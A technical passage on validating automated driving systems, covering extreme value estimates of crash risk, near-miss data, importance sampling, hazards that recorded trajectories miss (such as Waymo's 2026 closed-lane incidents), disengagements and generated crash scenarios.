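Here μ gives the location of the curve, σ its width and ξ the shape of its tail. The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − *F*(0). The threshold method keeps every event whose TTC falls below a limit *u*. The probability that such an event ends in a crash is then

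[1 + ξ*u* / σ]^(−1/ξ),

which becomes e^(−*u*/σ) when ξ is zero. In this formula σ again describes the spread of the values, but its size differs from that in the first one.

Most of the uncertainty lies in ξ. Suppose a recording has 1,000 conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds.

| ξ | Expected crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

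When ξ is negative, the tail has an end point. At ξ = −0.2 the end point is a TTC of exactly zero, so the model treats crashes as impossible. The standard error of ξ is about 0.1 when the curve is fitted to 100 conflicts and about 0.03 when it is fitted to 1,000, so 100 conflicts are too few to distinguish one crash from 17.

#### The Waymo study

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied the block method to Waymo's test-fleet recordings from six stretches of city road in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They computed a two-dimensional TTC, which assumes that both vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering angle. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, too short to divide into blocks, so they treated each pair of vehicles with a TTC below three seconds as a block and kept its lowest TTC. This gave 45 to 108 values per site. They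 left out pedestrians and cyclists.

To make up for the small samples, they fitted the two sites in each city together and let μ and σ depend on vehicle speed and acceleration. This improved the fit, but the tail estimate was unstable. In Phoenix, ξ was −0.55 in the simplest model and close to zero once speed and acceleration were included.

The simplest model for Los Angeles has μ = −1.885, σ = 0.73 and ξ = 0.02, which gives a crash probability, 1 − *F*(0), of about 8%. That would mean some 13 crashes among the 163 pairs of vehicles at the two sites, which is hard to believe. The preferred model estimates only about one pair with a TTC below 0.2 seconds at these sites. Both models were fitted to the same recordings, and their estimates differ most for the events closest to a crash.

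Anis and colleagues could not compare their estimates with real crashes, because Waymo had removed the places and dates from the data. They compared the preferred model with the observed near misses instead. The table gives the combined results for all six sites.

| TTC below | Estimated near misses | Observed near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 |
| 0.3 s | 9 | 6 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 2 |

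The model's estimate is about 10% too high at 0.9 seconds and about 50% too high at 0.5 seconds. The lowest two rows contain too few events to be conclusive on their own, but their errors are in the same direction, and a crash is more extreme than any event in the table.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the earlier work from single sites to whole corridors. Salah, Li and Wang's review, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), describes a corridor-wide successor that also includes road features and near misses with kerbs and barriers. These near misses matter for scenario elicitation because the challenger framework leaves out single-vehicle crashes.

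#### Using it to validate automated driving

Betschinske and colleagues find extreme value theory a promising way to reduce the distance a new system must drive before approval. Åsljung and colleagues had applied it to naturalistic driving data and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from far less driving than the −ln(α) / *A* formula requires. But the estimates depended heavily on the choice of criticality measure, and there are no accepted criteria for choosing one. Betschinske and colleagues also warn that the theory's mathematical conditions may not hold in a given application. The 20-second blocks illustrate this problem, because the theory describes the worst of many values and each block contains only one short encounter.

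The fitted curve is also of limited use for scenario elicitation because it gives a rate of crashes without describing any of them. Its crashes are all more severe versions of the recorded conflicts. It covers a cut-in whose TTC falls from one second to zero, but not a wheel coming off an oncoming truck, unless the recorded conflicts include similar events.

### Whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes

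All extrapolation of this kind assumes that a crash is a near-crash that went slightly further. Some evidence supports this assumption. Li, Shahane and colleagues found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both American states they studied. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence found that near-crashes carry information about crash risk if reviewers had rated their severity as high or moderate. Åsljung's estimates also agree with the traffic statistics, which supports the assumption at least for vehicles following one another.

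But a place can have many crashes and many near-crashes for different reasons, so a correlation between the two does not prove shared causes. There is also reason to expect differences, because a near-crash requires someone to react in time. If two drivers meet the same cut-in and one is looking at a phone, the attentive driver has a near-crash and the other has a crash. Recorded near-crashes therefore overrepresent attentive drivers and hazards that were visible early. If a child steps out from behind a van two seconds ahead of the car, the result tends to be a near-crash, while at half a second it tends to be a crash.

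Some types of crash have hardly any corresponding near-crashes. Many of the SHRP 2 crashes, for example, are low-risk tyre strikes, and drivers rarely make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a kerb.

The ratio of near-crashes to non-fatal crashes seems to differ between types of scenario. The rates that Ali and colleagues collected imply about 27 near-crashes in SHRP 2 for every non-fatal crash in the police records for turns at intersections, and about 70 for all other situations together. The police records count vehicles and SHRP 2 counts events, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. For fatal crashes, the two ratios are nearly equal, at about 16,000 and 17,000, which may be a coincidence.

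Near-crashes work well as a source of test scenarios even if their causes differ from those of crashes, because the ADS replaces the human driver. For example, a car may cut in the same way in both cases, with only the other driver's attention making the difference. Engineers can use near-crashes to estimate the number of crashes only if somebody has measured the ratio between the two for that type of scenario, which requires recorded crashes. Near-crashes therefore reduce the amount of data needed to find a hazard more than the amount needed to estimate how often it kills people.

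### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it hard to train networks to find these events. Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, so a network has great difficulty learning from ordinary driving.

In the SHRP 2 data, about one five-second clip in 82,000 contains a crash or near-crash. Developers train networks on small batches, and if a batch has 256 randomly chosen clips, only about one batch in 320 contains an event. From the other batches, the network learns only what ordinary driving looks like. When an event appears, it changes the weights abruptly, and the next event may be quite different.

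Choosing the clips deliberately solves this as long as there are enough events to choose from, but the rarer types have too few. The SHRP 2 events that Shi and colleagues used include 64 conflicts with cyclists. If those are nearly all that SHRP 2 recorded, there was about one every 540,000 miles, and collecting 1,000 examples would take about 540 million miles of driving. A detector could search a larger collection for more, but there are too few examples to train it to recognise these conflicts well.

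### Sampling rare cases in simulation

The main reply is that engineers can simulate dangerous cut-ins as often as they like and then weight the results by real frequencies. This is the importance sampling described for parameter distributions. In the example given there, an ADS crashed in one in 100,000 real cut-ins. Importance sampling produced about 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, while frequency-based sampling would need 10 million runs to produce as many.

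Engineers have to steer the simulator toward rare events to get this gain. Schallau and colleagues let CARLA's autopilot drive for 1,104 vehicle-hours and got a long tail of rare classes much like the one on real roads.

The gain also depends on knowing which cut-ins lead to crashes. Suppose the ADS has a second weakness, which also affects one in 100,000 real cut-ins, but the engineers' sampling draws such cases only once in a million runs. In 1,000 runs the weakness will almost certainly not appear, and the estimated crash probability will be half the true one, with no sign of the error. About once in a thousand such sets of runs, the weakness does appear. The single crash then has a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to 1%, which is 500 times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but engineers usually run it once. Betschinske and colleagues note that a good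 sampling distribution is especially hard to find when a scenario has many parameters.

Engineers could apply the same principle to recording by putting cameras where drivers often brake hard. A camera there should record the conflicts typical of that place much sooner. To estimate a rate for the whole road network, engineers would have to weight each conflict by how common such places are. Betschinske and colleagues found published methods for planning test routes with many interesting events, but none that made this correction for a real test drive. They doubt it would be easy, because routes differ in many ways, from curves to weather, and a place may have many conflicts for reasons unrelated to the features engineers measured.

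Simulation can supply thousands of the missing conflicts with cyclists for training detectors. The detector then sees these conflicts far more often than it would on the road, so its scores need the same kind of correction before they can be read as probabilities. It may also learn to recognise quirks of the simulator instead of the conflict, such as cyclists who all swerve in the same way. Checking for this requires real examples that the detector has not seen. If 20 of the 64 real examples were set aside for testing and the detector found 16 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

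## Hazards that recorded driving does not show

A hazard that occurs once in 10 million kilometres will turn up if people record enough driving, but some hazards never will. Suppose a hazard occurs *r* times per kilometre, and a recording preserves whatever makes it hazardous with probability *q*. Then *d* kilometres give *r* × *d* × *q* usable examples on average, which is zero at any distance if *q* is zero.

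Neurohr and colleagues point out that data-driven methods can find hazards only if the hazards leave traces in the recording. A recent series of robotaxi incidents left almost none of the traces that mining software looks for.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused its driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day.

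Waymo described similar incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

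The company updated the software in June so that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three followed a further software update on 6 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven incidents and was still working on a fix at the end of November.

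The table shows what a search of the trajectories could have found if a drone or roadside sensor had recorded these incidents as positions and speeds.

| Part of the incident | In the trajectories | Could a search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives through a closed lane at speed | Yes, as ordinary driving in a lane | Only if the map marks the lane as closed |
| Cones and ramp-closure signs | No, unless the software tracks them | By a written query, if tracked |
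| Workers and machines | Yes, if in view and tracked | If the car comes close to one |
| The software's reason for entering | No | No |
| Patrol cars hold back traffic | Yes, as slow vehicles | Perhaps as unusual motion, but not as a police instruction |
| A car passes them on the shoulder | Yes | By a rule on lane position |

A search for hard braking or a low time to collision (TTC) would have missed a car that drove steadily through an empty closed lane. Recordings of human drivers would have helped even less because most people see the cones and move over in time. Their trajectories show comfortable lane changes at the same place. Clustering these lane changes might lead an engineer to the closure, but the data would contain no sign that an automated driving system could drive into it.

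Waymo's logs contain camera images and the software's decisions, and its engineers knew about this type of hazard. The company's 2025 dataset of rare situations had a category for construction. The incidents continued after two software updates, so the engineers had to find the variants that the software could not handle, as well as the scenario class. School buses may be a similar case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo cars happened after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

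### What object lists leave out

Most mining methods use object lists, which do not record glare, spray or dirt on a lens, and which include an unusual object only if the tracking software has a class for it. Trajectory data can also leave out hazards that are part of the road itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of road in April 2026. A trajectory dataset would show the car approaching a stretch with no traffic, but not the flooding.

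Even when the list includes the right object, it may lack the important information. According to Claims Journal, the second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Trajectory data represents the officer as a pedestrian standing in a junction, without the hand signals.

These omissions also affect the scenarios that engineers generate. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles published before 2023 on generating concrete test scenarios. They sorted the content of the scenarios into five levels:

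1. The course and surface of the road
2. Lane markings, signs and traffic lights
3. Temporary changes that last more than a day, such as construction sites and closures
4. Road users
5. Weather

Generators that start from recorded data concentrate on the fourth level. The third level, which includes Waymo's construction zones, received the least attention on average.

The reviewers could not check whether any generator was complete, because there are too many possible elements, but one missing element is enough to show that a generator is incomplete. So they looked for specific elements, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. None of the automated generators covered all of them. The reviewers chose these elements from their own expertise, so the result does not show how much else is missing. It also predates most of the generators that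 use language models.

### Searching for triggering conditions

What counts as hazardous under ISO 21448 depends on the system under test, so the search for triggering conditions has to involve that system. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that data-driven scenario generators usually need no information about the system, while those based on optimisation, which repeatedly change a scenario's parameters to make a chosen score worse, often do.

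For glare, the score could be the distance at which the ADS first detects a stationary car. At 30 m/s, a vehicle that starts to brake after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. The optimiser varies the sun's height and the amount of spray, and runs the detection software on simulated images. Suppose the software detects the car at 180 metres with a high sun, at 120 metres with a low sun, and at 70 metres with a low sun and spray. Only the last distance is below 90 metres, so a low sun and spray together are a candidate triggering condition, although neither is one alone.

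Engineers then have to reproduce the effect with a real camera, because simulated glare may differ from real glare. The method also varies only the parameters that someone has included. If the simulator has no yellow lane markings, the optimiser cannot discover that they confuse the software.

Once engineers know the condition, they can estimate exposure to it from the recordings, even if nobody labelled glare. They can calculate the sun's position relative to a car's camera from the time and the car's location and heading. This does not work for datasets without times and places, such as the Waymo recordings that Anis and colleagues used to estimate crash risk.

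Engineers can also run the detection software on stored camera images and compare its output with human labels. If the software misses 2% of vehicles overall but 15% when the road is wet, wet roads need closer testing. The images show real glare and spray, but only from conditions the cars drove through. This method works only if researchers have kept the images.

### How people behave around automated vehicles

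Most mined scenarios come from traffic in which everyone assumed that the other vehicles had human drivers. Neurohr and colleagues note that a set of scenarios that is complete when engineers compile it may be incomplete when the system goes into service, because human drivers may change their behaviour around automated vehicles and because new objects, types of vehicle and traffic rules may appear. They conclude that developers have to monitor automated vehicles throughout their working life and update the scenarios. They do not estimate how much drivers' behaviour might change.

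Even a small change in how people drive around a robotaxi could matter, because rare values are affected the most in proportion. Suppose the gaps at cut-ins vary as in the earlier tailgating example, with a median of 40 metres and about 2.5% of gaps below 15 metres. If drivers expect a robotaxi to brake for them and the median falls by 20% to 32 metres, gaps below 15 metres become 2.6 times as common, at 6.5%. Importance sampling would not correct this, because its weights come from the distribution measured around human drivers.

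The driving style of the ADS also affects how often it meets a scenario. An ADS that follows the vehicle ahead at a longer distance than the recorded drivers did leaves more room for others to cut in, so it may meet more cut-ins per hour, most of them with comfortable gaps.

Test-fleet logs record people around automated vehicles, so they are the obvious source for measuring these effects, but they only describe reactions to one company's vehicles at one time. People may keep their distance from a vehicle they have never seen before, and become bolder once they learn that it always gives way. Their behaviour could change again if a software update makes the ADS brake differently.

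### Where, when and whom researchers record

If the recording sites do not represent the operational design domain (ODD), researchers can often correct the statistics by weighting each type of road by its share of driving time in the ODD. Suppose a team records 9,000 hours on motorways, with one serious conflict per 1,000 hours, and 1,000 hours in cities, with five per 1,000 hours. The average is 1.4 conflicts per 1,000 hours. For a robotaxi that spends 80% of its time in cities and the rest on motorways, the expected rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 conflicts per 1,000 hours, three times the recorded average.

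Weighting cannot make up for a lack of data, however. The city rate in this example is based on only five conflicts, and the 95% interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7. The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 to 9.5 per 1,000 hours, even if the motorway rate is exact. If the team never records at night, weighting cannot produce an estimate for night driving, because there is no night rate to weight.

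Recorded driving can also miss construction closures, which may last for a night or a few weeks. A sample as small as highD can easily contain no closure of a particular kind, and researchers who choose sites for free-flowing traffic may even avoid closures. If volunteer drivers are more careful than the average driver, weighting by age or mileage does not correct for this, because nobody measured their caution.

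Events are lost more permanently if the vehicle stores data only when a recording trigger fires. SHRP 2 kept complete trips, so reviewers could keep finding near-crashes after the project ended. A production car that sends back only the seconds around hard braking would not store an event in which it drove steadily into a closed lane, so a better search program could not find that event later.

### Crash records

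Police records include fatal crashes and single-vehicle crashes, which trajectory datasets rarely contain. The records also describe conditions such as ice or darkness, if the officer noted them. But officers reconstruct events afterwards, so glare may be missing from the record if the driver didn't mention it.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, describe crash data as sparse, unevenly distributed across crash types and inconsistent in format. Some of the data are structured reports, and others are video or reconstructed trajectories. Only a small part contains trajectories complete enough to train a generator directly.

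Engineers also need to sort the causes of human crashes before using them as test scenarios. A drunk driver who drifts into the next lane is an important challenger if the ADS is in that lane, but that cause disappears if the ADS replaces the drunk driver. Human crash records also leave out failures that only an ADS would have, many of which do not lead to a crash. Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn would not appear in any database that records only collisions.

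Recall reports cover some of these failures, including ones without a collision. Waymo's report to NHTSA identifies two software weaknesses that trajectories could not have shown. However, it describes the seven entries of 18 May in one sentence, without speeds, positions or cone spacing. An engineer at another company could write a functional scenario from it, but would have to choose the parameter ranges.

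### Disengagements

In a disengagement, a test driver takes over from the automation, or the system hands over control. Each one points to a situation that the driver judged or the software classified as too difficult, so disengagements are a source of scenarios that are hard for an ADS in particular.

To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers simulate the drive with the software still in control. Suppose a test car at 15 m/s approaches a cyclist riding ahead at 5 m/s, and the driver takes over at a distance of 30 metres, when the time to collision (TTC) is three seconds. In the simulation, the software brakes 18 metres from the cyclist. The car then needs to decelerate at 10² / (2 × 18) = 2.8 m/s², so there would have been no crash and the driver was only being cautious. If the software never reacts, the simulated car hits the cyclist at a relative speed of 10 m/s.

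When engineers simulate what would have happened without a driver's takeover, the result depends on the input the simulator gives the software. If the software missed a cyclist because of low sun, but the simulator supplies a clean list of objects, the software receives the cyclist's position and brakes. The simulation then makes the takeover look unnecessary and hides a dangerous perception failure. To avoid this, engineers have to reproduce the camera images, including the glare, from positions that the real car never reached.

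Disengagements also over-represent problems that a person noticed in time, and include few cases in which the software was wrong and the driver suspected nothing. Driverless cars have no test driver on board, and they drove nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The freeway incidents happened to driverless cars, so no one on board could take over. During the pause, Waymo continued freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel, which should produce disengagement records.

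### Expert hazard analysis

Experts can add hazards that nobody has recorded by taking a function of the system, such as recognising that a lane is closed, and asking how it could fail. The software might miss the closure if cones are missing, or recognise it too late if a truck hides the sign. It might also recognise the closure but still enter the lane to avoid another hazard. This last possibility matches one of the causes that Waymo gave for the May incidents, but listing it after the event does not show that an analyst would have thought of it in advance.

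The analysis gives no frequencies, so engineers still need recordings or road statistics to estimate exposure. Neurohr and colleagues add that anyone who excludes a class of scenarios has to justify doing so, whether the classes came from experts or from data. An explicit list makes that justification possible because a reviewer can see what is missing.

Birkemeyer and colleagues found that expert-based scenarios covered all five levels about equally, but that creating them does not scale. Combinational generators, which break scenarios into elements and combine them systematically, can automate part of this work. If each of the five levels has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of values from different levels.

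This finds faults that two conditions cause together, such as cones on a wet road. But any three levels have 64 combinations of values, and 16 scenarios can contain at most 16 of them. The small set therefore misses any fault that requires one of the other combinations, which make up at least three quarters of the total. Some combinations are also unrealistic, and the method does not estimate how often the realistic ones occur.

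### Generated crashes

Generators can also produce crashes in large numbers. Many generators search for movements that make another vehicle hit the ego vehicle. Peng and colleagues found that in two such generators the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas drivers in real crashes usually brake before impact.

The generator CrashSim starts from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded city scenes of 20 seconds each. Given a bird's-eye image and a description of a scene, a vision-language model selects a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The software then retrieves a similar crash from a small library of trajectories reconstructed from SHRP 2. A diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing random noise, moves the vehicles so that their timing and relative motion resemble those of the real crash. The resulting dataset, nuCrash, has more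 than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

The crashes that CrashSim retrieves make its generated drivers more realistic. Emergency reactions take up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes and 12% in those it generates without retrieval. The generated drivers still react less than real ones, which may make the test harder than a real encounter.

The mix of crash types is also close to American crash statistics. Matching them exactly would require moving about 9% of the generated scenarios to another of five broad categories, compared with 28% without the vision-language model. But the model's instructions included these statistics, which explains part of the agreement. Lane-change crashes are still too common because the nuScenes recordings contain many vehicles side by side. The choice of recording sites therefore affects the mix of generated crashes.

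Peng and colleagues ran five planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path, on both datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 on nuScenes and 0.58 on nuCrash. Generated crashes can reveal differences that do not show up in ordinary driving. They are less useful for testing perception, because the planners work from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles. All the generated hazards are also conflicts between vehicles, so a planner could do well on nuCrash and still drive between cones into an empty closed lane.
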